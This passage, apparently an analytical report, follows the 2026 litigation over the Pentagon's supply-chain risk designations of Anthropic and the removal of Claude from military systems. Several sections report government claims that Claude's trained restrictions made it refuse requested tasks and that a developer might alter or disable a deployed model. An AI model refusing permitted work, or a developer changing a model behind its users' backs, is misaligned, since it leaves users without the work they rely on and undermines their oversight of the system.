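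Lockheed Martin said it would follow Trump's and the Pentagon's direction and look to other suppliers. It expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single company's language model, though it said this before it could have finished replacing anything. Michael wanted the same kind of arrangement for the Pentagon, but Palantir probably could not have said its work on Maven was as independent of any one model.

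The Pentagon told contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic and to start phasing it out. Contractors could rebuild their products around OpenAI, Google or xAI, or remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly if the dispute ended. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting on an agreement before the deadline. That bet was reasonable in March, when the two sides had only just stopped negotiating, but it got worse as the months passed.

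The orders moved slowly down the hierarchy. Davies's second memo, with its deadline of 29 September, was dated 2 April, but the Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May. Breaking Defense reported that this order was less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which develops technology for the service, wrote to its contractors on 9 July. The laboratory told them to find and report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and to remove them all by 1 September.

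A contractor that first learned of the requirement from that letter had 23 days to search its systems and 54 to clear them. More than half of the Pentagon's 180 days had already passed, but some contractors had received an earlier notice.

The search could be very difficult because the laboratory's notice covered anything provided by Anthropic or its affiliates, and software companies often build their products on one another's. For example, a contractor might design aircraft parts with a program from a second company, which buys the program's help feature from a third, and that feature might run on Claude. The contractor, which has never dealt with Anthropic, may not know it is using Claude. It can ask its supplier, but the supplier may have to ask its own supplier, and the answer could change with the next software update.

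Contractors also had to replace Claude while Anthropic's lawsuits were still undecided. Breaking Defense pointed out that if the government lost, a judge could require the Pentagon and its contractors to undo much of the work they were rushing to finish.

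## The first court rulings, March to August 2026

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March 2026, four days after the Pentagon announced the designation. By the end of August, it had won most of its case in California but lost the first ruling in Washington. Anthropic agreed from the start that the Pentagon could stop using Claude, so the Pentagon kept removing it while judges considered the government's other actions.

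### One dispute in two courts

Under FASCSA, a company has to challenge its exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic could take the rest of its complaint to a trial court, and it chose one in San Francisco. Judge Rita Lin heard its challenge there to the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's post as case 3:26-cv-01996. Lin had no power over the FASCSA designation, so Anthropic could win every point before her and still be unable to work for the Pentagon.

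Anthropic's main claim in California was retaliation. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing people or companies for speaking about public matters. A company that sues has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If the company shows all this, the government has to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Most of the argument in California was about that last step.

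Anthropic also claimed that the government had violated its Fifth Amendment right to due process by damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without warning it or hearing its side. It argued that Hegseth had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review agency decisions, by exceeding his authority under section 3252, skipping required steps and giving reasons that did not fit the evidence. It said that Trump had no authority for his order and that the civilian agencies had no legal basis for carrying it out.

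### The March injunction

Anthropic first asked for a preliminary injunction. It had to show that it would probably win the case, that without an injunction it would suffer harm no later judgment could repair, and that granting one would serve the public interest.

The government replied that refusing the Pentagon's terms was conduct, not speech, and that if Anthropic had agreed to them, "the challenged actions would not have occurred". Lin wrote in her 26 March opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government had answered the wrong question. She needed to know what officials would have done if Anthropic had refused the same terms but kept quiet about it.

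The best evidence on that point was the Pentagon's own memorandum supporting the designation, in which Michael complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon and was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials do not normally cite press coverage to justify a security finding. Lin also pointed out that Anthropic's limits had applied to Claude Gov from the beginning, while the government was vetting and praising the company.

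The posts by Trump and Hegseth are more ambiguous. Both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which Lin took to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been cordial. But they also attacked Anthropic's terms of service in the same posts, and "strong-arm" could equally describe a supplier that refuses to compromise on a contract. Hegseth had threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei published his refusal, and had offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. This supports the government's account. Still, newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and the government had to prove that the coverage made no difference.

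Lin found the government's response hard to explain as a contract dispute because it was so broad. Trump's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Hegseth's would have barred a company from being a defense contractor if its customer-service chatbot ran on Claude. Neither restriction would make a military operation safer. At the hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer said that Hegseth's ban on contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all". The lawyer answered "I don't know" when Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it.

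The government's account of the danger also changed within a week. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. After Anthropic denied having the access needed to do this, Michael's next declaration, on 24 March, discussed only the risk from updates.

Lin assumed, without deciding, that an American company could be an "adversary" under section 3252. She thought the designation would probably fail anyway, because Congress had written the law for hidden acts such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. This cautious approach left open whether the Pentagon could use the law against an American supplier that had tampered with its product.

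Anthropic reported that three deals worth more than $180 million in total had collapsed close to signing. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars, depending on how broadly customers read them. The government did not dispute that Anthropic would be unable to recover these losses from it later. One outside brief called the measures "attempted corporate murder". Lin wrote that they might not be murder but would cripple the company.

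Lin's injunction barred 17 agencies, including the Pentagon, from carrying out Trump's order. It also barred the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the section 3252 designation. The government had asked her to make Anthropic put up security in case the injunction forced agencies into unwanted spending on Claude. Lin set the amount at $100 because the injunction did not require anyone to buy Claude.

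### The D.C. Circuit's refusal in April

On 8 April 2026, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and found almost no precedent on them. They ruled against Anthropic because they thought a suspension would do more harm than waiting.

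The two courts assessed the harm to Anthropic differently. Lin had held that an ongoing violation of constitutional rights is itself irreparable harm, even if the victim keeps speaking. The Washington judges thought Anthropic's interests were mainly financial and noted that the company had not shown that the designation was silencing it. They also cited against the company Amodei's assurance to customers that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of them, and his statement to employees that the public saw Anthropic "as the heroes". But the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose some money it could never recover.

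They weighed this against the war with Iran, writing that a suspension would force the military to "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during a major conflict. This seems overstated for the Pentagon's own contracts with Anthropic, which it could have ended in the ordinary way with or without the designation. The argument is stronger for other contractors, because the designation let the Pentagon keep Claude out of the work they did for it. Lin later answered that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors, and that nobody at the Pentagon had explained in the record why those rules were inadequate.

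The judges agreed to hear the case quickly and set oral argument for 19 May. They asked both sides to address whether the court had jurisdiction yet, whether the Pentagon had taken any specific procurement action against Anthropic, and whether the company could affect its models before or after delivery. A divided panel ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, as reported in Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

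In *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026), the law firm Kilpatrick saw "tension" between the April order and Lin's injunction. The two rulings conflicted mostly over how to weigh harm in wartime. The Washington judges had not yet taken a position on the law itself, so they had not disagreed with Lin that Anthropic would probably win in California.

### The appeal to the Ninth Circuit

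On 2 April, the government appealed Lin's injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court gave the government until 30 April to explain why the injunction was wrong, according to the Associated Press's *Trump admin appeals ruling that blocked action in Anthropic dispute* (2026).

Lin had delayed her injunction for seven days to give the government time to ask the Ninth Circuit for an emergency order, but it never did. On 22 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the government instead asked to pause proceedings until the D.C. Circuit ruled, arguing that the two cases overlapped. Both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold, and it was still on hold in late August.

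The government probably saw little to gain by hurrying. The FASCSA designation still kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts, and the Washington judges had just shown more sympathy for the military's position than Lin had.

### The argument about trust

Lin held another hearing on 30 July to consider summary judgment, which is a final decision without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Parloff (2026) covered it live for Lawfare in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Lin began by saying that the government's evidence was largely the same as in March and that its position had, if anything, got worse.

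By now the government's case depended on trust. Its lawyer, James Harlow, said that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check whether the manufacturer built it to specification, but cannot do the same with a frontier model. Each new version gives the developer another chance to add a restriction without telling anyone. This is the government's best argument, because a model's behavior is hard to predict from its internal numbers and no set of tests can cover every prompt a soldier might type.

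Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that all this was equally true of every frontier AI company. The government needed some reason to think Anthropic in particular would tamper with a model. Harlow pointed to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, its public and internal criticism of the Pentagon, and the executive's question about a military operation. He also cited the CDC's trouble with refusals in 2025 to show how a built-in restriction could get in the way. When Lin asked what the executive's question had been, Harlow said it was not suitable for the public record, so she could hardly weigh it.

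Harlow argued that Lin should apply the *Pickering* test, which is named after a 1968 Supreme Court decision and comes from cases about public employees. It gives the government more freedom to respond to the speech of people who work for it, and courts have extended it to contractors. Lin asked what would happen if the government ended the defense contracts of everyone who had ever criticized the president, on the ground that it could no longer trust them. Harlow said the test would still apply, and that whether the government had violated the First Amendment would depend on the facts it could present. His answer did not help the government, because it suggested that "trust" could justify almost anything.

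In its brief for summary judgment, the government denied that the case involved retaliation, asserting that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue". It also argued that officials angry about Amodei's public statements would not have kept negotiating with him. Lin thought they could punish the company in public and still make a quiet deal with it afterwards.

The continued talks also fit the simpler explanation that Hegseth used the designation to make Anthropic sign. If so, he was reacting more to Anthropic's refusal than to its criticism, and the retaliation claim would be weaker than Lin thought. But that motive would not make the designation lawful, because Congress did not write section 3252 to give the Pentagon leverage in contract talks.

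### The ruling of 27 August

Lin issued her 59-page final ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August. She ruled for Anthropic on its retaliation and due process claims, and on its claims that Hegseth had broken the procurement law.

Lin now had new evidence on retaliation. The government had written that its real worry was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights. Lin concluded that signing the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company, but in March the government's lawyers had told her that signing would have prevented everything. The contradiction badly damaged the government's case in court, though it is weaker evidence of what Hegseth was thinking in February, before the lawyers had started writing briefs.

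She declined to use the *Pickering* test because it covers the government's dealings with its own contractors and these measures went much further. Hegseth had threatened companies over business that had nothing to do with the military, and the public announcements looked like a warning to others. She added that Anthropic would win under that test too.

The due process ruling is perhaps the easiest to defend. Anthropic could have written a letter correcting Michael's mistake about its access to running models, but it saw his reasons only after it sued. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". That decision required the government to give such a company notice and the unclassified evidence before applying the label, unless the government could show a particular need for urgency.

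In that case, the D.C. Circuit had left the label in place while the Pentagon redid the procedure. The government asked Lin to do the same. She refused because she had found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk, and redoing the procedure could not change that.

Hegseth also failed to follow the required procedure. The law required him to tell Congress what milder measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent to committees did not discuss any. The government called the procedural errors harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin replied that Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had received complete information. That is hard to believe, since he had already written "This decision is final" on X, but Congress presumably required these steps because officials can be too sure of themselves.

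Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, because the company had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. She held that his order was unlawful regardless of his general authority over federal purchasing, because it punished speech and gave Anthropic no hearing. She also dismissed all claims against four bodies that had done nothing to carry out the order, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration.

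### Declining to buy and punishing a supplier

Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation set aside, and to a permanent injunction against all three measures. She left the exact terms to a separate order. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay because agencies had been under the preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

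As in the March injunction of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the judge left the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and did not order it to use Claude.

Suppose a Pentagon office has a Claude subscription that expires in September. If the office wants a model without usage limits, the official in charge can let the subscription lapse, because that is a decision about what the Pentagon buys. She cannot cancel it to carry out Hegseth's post. She also cannot tell a contractor to remove Claude from its own payroll department, because that would use the Pentagon's buying power to stop others from dealing with Anthropic.

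Lin also ruled against eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, even though their orders ended only their own use of Claude. The agencies called this "internal IT housekeeping", but they had openly acted to carry out Trump's order, most of them within hours. She also ruled against the Pentagon's removal orders of early March, which relied on Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. On the same claim, she ruled for five other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

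The distinction is therefore sound in principle but hard to enforce. An agency may stop buying Claude because it dislikes the contract terms, but not because it dislikes what Amodei said about them. Officials who cite the contract terms in writing will usually be safe from legal challenge, even if Amodei's statements mattered more to them. Lin could identify the motive in this case mainly because Trump, Hegseth and Michael had been open about it.

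### Why the phaseout continued

The Pentagon therefore still had two lawful ways to remove Claude after losing in California. It could replace the model through ordinary purchasing decisions, and it could rely on the FASCSA designation, which Lin could not review. She also did not rule on the Pentagon's second removal memo, dated 2 April.

Harlow told Lin in July that the Pentagon was still winding down its use of Anthropic's products and would finish by 30 September. MeriTalk reported a deadline of 29 September and said Michael had described the transition in June as about two-thirds complete. MeriTalk attributed the deadline to Trump's order, but Lin had blocked that order, so a deadline that depended on it would have been unlawful. The date matches the April memo.

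So contractors who feared that a victory for Anthropic would force them to undo months of work did not have to undo it. Lin's rulings mattered more to civilian agencies. Mongan said in July that most of these agencies had continued to work with Anthropic, two had paused their contracts, and he knew of none that had canceled since the injunction. Harlow said several of these arrangements were small trials due to end in August anyway.

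| Measure | Legal status at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Unlawful; Lin barred the agencies she had enjoined from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Unlawful and blocked; the government conceded that no statute supported it |
| Section 3252 designation | Unlawful and blocked |
| FASCSA designation | In force; the D.C. Circuit had not yet ruled on whether it was lawful |
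| Replacing Claude through ordinary purchasing | Lawful and under way |

The government was expected to fight the August ruling, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Its only confirmed appeal to the Ninth Circuit is the April appeal against the preliminary injunction. It is unclear whether the government also appealed the final judgment.

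## The appeals court decision of September 2026 and the request for rehearing

On 25 September 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority rejected all of Anthropic's arguments: that the exclusion was arbitrary, that FASCSA did not authorize it, and that it violated the Constitution. The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation, without deciding whether it was lawful.

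The decision covers two cases, the first of which is No. 26-1049, the challenge Anthropic filed in March. The docket of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit shows that by early June the Pentagon had answered a request to reconsider the designation. Later that month the judges added the second case, No. 26-1162, which presumably challenged that answer. The judges had agreed to hear the first case quickly, but they asked twice for more written argument after the hearing on 19 May, so the decision took until late September.

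The result was not very surprising after that hearing. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson openly criticized Hegseth's decision. Fifteen of the sixteen outside briefs listed in the opinion supported Anthropic, including one from Catholic theologians and one from retired military officers, but they did not persuade the majority.

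### The meaning of "manipulate"

FASCSA's definition of supply-chain risk covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow, so the case depended largely on how broadly the words "manipulate" and "deny" apply.

Anthropic argued that Congress was thinking of hostile states and other bad actors, and that the definition therefore requires ill intent. The majority read the words more broadly. It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that joined a brief supporting Anthropic. On the majority's reading, the test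 is what a supplier does, and its motive is irrelevant.

For example, Anthropic trains Claude not to help anyone make biological weapons. By the majority's definitions, this is manipulation that denies a function, because Anthropic skillfully arranges the model's design so that the model declines to allow a use. The definitions apply even though Anthropic announces the restriction and almost everyone approves of it. A future Claude that refused to choose targets for an autonomous weapon would also fit them.

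Henderson's dissent was entirely about this reading of the statute. She applied the same rules of interpretation as the majority, together with the law's legislative history, and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, summarizes her view that this history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

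She also objected to the consequences of the majority's "sterilized definition." Under it, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Every supplier with firm contract terms would automatically meet that definition, so it would not be much use for identifying risk.

The wording partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the listed acts, which suggests that the others do not require malice, and "any person" is very broad. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind. The majority's reading also covers ordinary behavior. A software company that suspends an account over an unpaid bill has declined to allow a use, and it is hard to believe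 that Congress considered this a supply-chain attack.

The law professor Kevin Frazier also criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats. But he accepts in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) that legislative history cannot decide a case by itself, and many judges now give it little weight. Henderson's reading seems closer to what Congress was trying to do after the Kaspersky and Huawei cases, though the majority's is defensible if one starts from the individual words.

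### The evidence the majority found ample

Under the broad definition, the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile, so it needed much less evidence. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion, and he gave three reasons in the opening pages of the opinion. First, Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Second, those restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing tasks government users requested. Third, there had been a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

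The opinion describes the restrictions built into Claude. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy. Katsas quoted Amodei's statement that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A military customer could reasonably find this worrying, because a model that weighs principles, unlike an ordinary program that does what its code specifies, may refuse a request that nobody thought to test.

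The majority's worst case was that an over-restricted model would shut down and cause a military operation to fail, which Katsas called a "deeply sobering prospect," as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic cannot shut down a model already running on a classified network. The realistic risk is that the model would unexpectedly refuse a task because of how Anthropic trained it before delivery, and the Pentagon's tests might miss this.

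The evidence that Anthropic would cause such a failure is weaker. The government's main example in the California case, the CDC's trouble with refusals, involved the commercial version of Claude. Michael had accepted that the existing terms allowed the use of Claude in the overseas operation, so it is a little odd to treat that episode as a real contract dispute, although it plainly made officials uneasy.

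The majority upheld the designation on this evidence partly because it thought judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" on assessments of national security. Lin had examined much the same material in August, but in her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she called the record "slim."

FASCSA also required Hegseth to find that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available. In June, three months after the designation, a presidential memo required AI vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on, Constantin reports. This rule is one such measure, because it directly addresses the fear of tampering and does far less damage to the supplier than a designation. But it would be hard to enforce against a restriction hidden in training, and it would not have given the Pentagon the contract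 terms it wanted.

### Notice after the exclusion

Hegseth used the exception for urgent cases. It lets an agency head "temporarily delay" notice to the supplier, but requires notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable" afterwards. Anthropic received an email on 4 March, a day after Hegseth's formal determination, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said in its brief that it did not receive the written determination until 19 March.

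The majority held that the Pentagon had "promptly notified" Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair opportunity to contest them. It rejected the due process claim on the same basis. The dates partly support the majority, since one day is prompt and even fifteen days is not very long. Anthropic also received a decision on reconsideration, but only about three months after the exclusion took effect.

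The better objection is that a chance to respond is worth less after the decision, because an official who has announced that a company is a security risk has to admit a mistake to change course.

It is also unclear what the Pentagon gained by acting first. Warning a secret saboteur is dangerous because it might do its damage before the exclusion starts. But Hegseth had announced the designation on X on 27 February, so he had already given up any surprise. The remaining argument for acting quickly is that the war with Iran began the next day, and a month's delay would have left contractors free to build Claude into more military systems. That is a real drawback, but perhaps not a very large one, because the Pentagon itself was keeping Claude for six months.

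### The First Amendment claim

On retaliation, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Claude because Anthropic refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because the company supported more government regulation of AI. The majority concluded that in the American system the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

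The majority's account fits Hegseth's offer to drop the threatened designation if Anthropic signed. But Lin relied mainly on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, not on its support for regulation. An official who does not care about a company's views on regulation might still want to punish it for embarrassing him in the newspapers.

Henderson, the only one of the three judges who would have ruled for Anthropic, did not discuss the constitutional claims. She did not need to, because a designation that FASCSA does not authorize is unlawful whatever the motive. As a result, no judge in Washington has endorsed the retaliation claim.

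### Where the two courts conflict

CCIA wrote that the D.C. Circuit "found the opposite" of what Lin had found. Deutscher (2026), in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*, writes that the courts reached different results because they were applying different laws. Both accounts are partly right.

| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Designation reviewed | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
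| Who can pose the risk, under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Supplier that openly insists on limits | Not a supply-chain risk | Can be a supply-chain risk |
| Pentagon's evidence | "Slim" | "Ample" |
| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's speech | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Required before the exclusion | Sufficient after the exclusion |

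Both readings of "supply-chain risk" can be correct, because "adversary" and "subvert" in section 3252 imply hostility more clearly than "any person" and "manipulate" in FASCSA. A company could therefore fall outside section 3252, the older law, but within FASCSA. Still, the two judges clearly also disagree about what kind of danger Congress had in mind.

The two courts can both be right about Hegseth's motive only if he used one law to punish Anthropic's speech and the other purely to protect military systems. Nobody has offered a reason to believe that he did, and he made both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations and on the basis of the same memorandum. The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin also reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the breadth of those measures was some of her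 best evidence of retaliation. The Washington judges were reviewing an exclusion limited to Pentagon work.

The courts also conflict over notice. FASCSA has an exception for urgent cases, but a statute cannot waive the Constitution's requirement of due process. So the question in both courts was whether the Pentagon had a good enough reason to act before hearing from Anthropic. Lin thought it did not, relying partly on the D.C. Circuit's own August decision requiring notice to Hesai. The day after that decision, Anthropic sent the D.C. Circuit a letter about a new authority, probably the Hesai case.

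Neither court can overrule the other. Lin's judgment can be appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which may find the Washington opinion persuasive but does not have to follow it. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin on the Constitution, two federal appeals courts would disagree about the same official's conduct, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to take the case.

### What contractors had to do

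The ruling left contractors' immediate duties unchanged, because the FASCSA designation had been in force since March and no court had suspended it. Contractors still had to keep Claude out of their work on Pentagon contracts, and the deadline in the Pentagon's second removal memo was four days away. They could use Claude in commercial work and for other agencies, since Lin had blocked Hegseth's wider ban.

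Stanciuc wrote that the label bars "the military and its contractors from using Anthropic's Claude models". A compliance officer could read this as a ban on all use, which is broader than the government's description of the designation.

Some contractors may give up Claude altogether anyway. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Dropping Claude can make sense for a small company whose programmers work on military and civilian projects on the same day, because proving that nobody used Claude on military work could cost more than changing to another model.

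The decision has more implications for other suppliers than for Anthropic's customers. Under the majority's definition, OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon also carries a supply-chain risk, because OpenAI runs safety software that can decline requests and keeps the power to update it. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement and has shown no sign of wanting to exclude OpenAI, but if the relationship went bad, it could cite the same software as grounds for a designation. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. That would be sensible even if the majority is right that Anthropic's speech played no part in its exclusion, because no supplier can be sure how the next secretary will react.

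### Anthropic's petition of 13 October

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider its decision or, failing that, asked for a rehearing en banc, meaning by all the court's active judges. A majority of those judges must vote to grant an en banc rehearing.

Anthropic argued that the case raises "questions of exceptional importance" and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own precedent and Lin's ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The conflict with Lin's ruling is probably the least useful of these arguments, because a trial judge's opinion does not bind an appeals court. A conflict with the D.C. Circuit's decision in Hesai would matter more, because one of the main reasons a full court rehears a case is to keep its own decisions consistent.

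Anthropic mainly objected that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It repeated that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and said the majority had overlooked what it called straightforward evidence of retaliation. It also warned that American companies would risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

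"Virtually unchecked" is an exaggeration, but not a large one. The law covers information technology, so it poses little risk to a company that sells boots to the Army. The secretary must still put his findings in writing, and the supplier can still go to court. But most of these checks depend on the secretary's own judgment. He decides whether national security requires the exclusion, whether milder measures would work and whether the matter is too urgent for notice, and the majority deferred to him. Before the ruling, a supplier could at least argue that it was not a saboteur. That argument does not help now, because the supplier's intentions no longer matter.

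The government can respond by repeating its argument that no private company should set the military's rules. But that is a reason to choose another supplier, which the Pentagon could have done without a designation.

The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation, and no written response from the government was public when Bot Mutiny reported on the petition the next day. This silence means little, because under the federal appeals rules the government may respond to a rehearing petition only if the court asks it to. Courts ordinarily ask for a response before granting a petition, so a request for one would be the first sign that the judges were taking the petition seriously.

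### Morse's forecast

On 20 November Samuel Morse predicted in Lawfare that the full court would probably rehear the case. The court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, according to his article, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

Three cases show that the full court is willing to overturn a ruling for the executive, but they are little evidence of how often it does. A forecast also requires the number of times a losing party asked it to. Three grants out of six petitions would strongly support Morse's position, while three out of sixty would be a rate of one in twenty. Appeals courts refuse the great majority of rehearing petitions, so the true rate is probably closer to one in twenty.

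Rehearing petitions in major cases like this one presumably succeed more often than average. But the record looks more encouraging than it was, because the full court's decision to take up a case is part of why people tend to remember it as major. The court's membership has also changed since 2018. Judges are usually more reluctant to overrule the executive on military suppliers during a war than on most other subjects.

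The details of Anthropic's case are better evidence of whether the court will grant rehearing than the three precedents. The panel split, and the dissenter, Henderson, was appointed by George H. W. Bush, so her objection is hard to dismiss as partisan. The majority's reading of FASCSA also matters beyond Anthropic, because any agency head can use the same law against a technology supplier. But this was the first important ruling on the statute, so it has little earlier interpretation to contradict. A judge who dislikes the decision might also prefer to wait for a case that does not involve the military in wartime. The petition seems to have a real chance, better than most, but Morse's three cases do not make rehearing likely.

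The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit as ongoing in mid-November, and there was no known order on the petition for rehearing by early December. Even if the judges grant the petition, contractors will not immediately be able to use Claude in Pentagon work. The designation took effect in March without any court's approval, and it will stay in force until a court suspends it or sets it aside, or the Pentagon withdraws it.

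## The October 2026 statement and the evidence about when use ended

Ten days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation, the Pentagon said that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC reported the statement on 5 October 2026, and news sites abroad soon repeated it. That evening, *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (Ferreira, 2026), an article in the Portuguese daily Observador, reported that the Pentagon had completely stopped using Claude. The earliest reports of the statement are from 5 October, although at least one online account dates it to September.

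The BBC also had sources who contradicted what Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had told reporters in September. The main claims about when use ended, or was due to end, cover different things:

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth | Anthropic would serve for no more than six months, to late August | The Pentagon |
| 10 September | Michael | About 90 percent had moved, and the rest would by the end of the month | Classified systems |
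| 10 September | Michael | All of the work had moved "months ago" | Maven and other Palantir work |
| 5 October | The BBC's unnamed sources | Claude was still in use in late September | Maven |
| 5 October | The Pentagon | It "has ceased the use" | Anthropic products |

### Michael's 90 percent

Vincent reported that Michael gave his figures to a small group of reporters at a defense industry conference. It is unclear what he was counting. Suppose the Pentagon has ten classified systems that use Claude, nine with 100 users each and one with 9,000. Moving the nine small systems off Claude would complete 90 percent of the job by number of systems, but about 91 percent of users would still have Claude. Michael said that Maven, the best-known system, had already moved, so in reality the last tenth may have been small.

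According to MeriTalk, he had said in June that the transition was about two-thirds complete. If both figures measure the same thing, the Pentagon moved about 23 percentage points in roughly three months, and at that pace the last tenth would have taken until mid-October or later. To finish by 5 October, the Pentagon would have had to speed up at the end, when the most difficult systems usually remain. That is plausible with a deadline approaching, but the statement included no figures.

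Michael's 90 percent also means that, by his own account, some classified systems were still using Claude on 10 September. The BBC's sources contradicted him by saying that the military was still using Claude in Maven, but continued use elsewhere would have been consistent with his account.

### Whether Claude was still in Maven

Among other outlets, the Russian-language site Hronika.info describes the BBC's sources most fully, in a short article titled *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026). It says they included former military personnel and contractors, who confirmed that Claude was actively being used to analyse data as recently as the week before. That week began on 28 September, one day before the Pentagon's last official deadline. This use is plausible because a source told CBS News in March that the military mainly used Claude to sift through intelligence reports.

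Second-hand accounts like this one can lose or change details. The Korean report by 정, which also credits the BBC, misdescribes the September court ruling as a refusal to suspend the designation, when the judges had upheld it. Translation may also have changed a word like "active", so the word is weak evidence.

Michael spoke on the record and presumably had his staff's count of what had moved. But he was defending his own policy, and he had already been forced to drop his claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation. The BBC's sources may have known Maven better from daily work, but former military personnel could have been repeating what friends told them, and nobody outside the BBC can question them.

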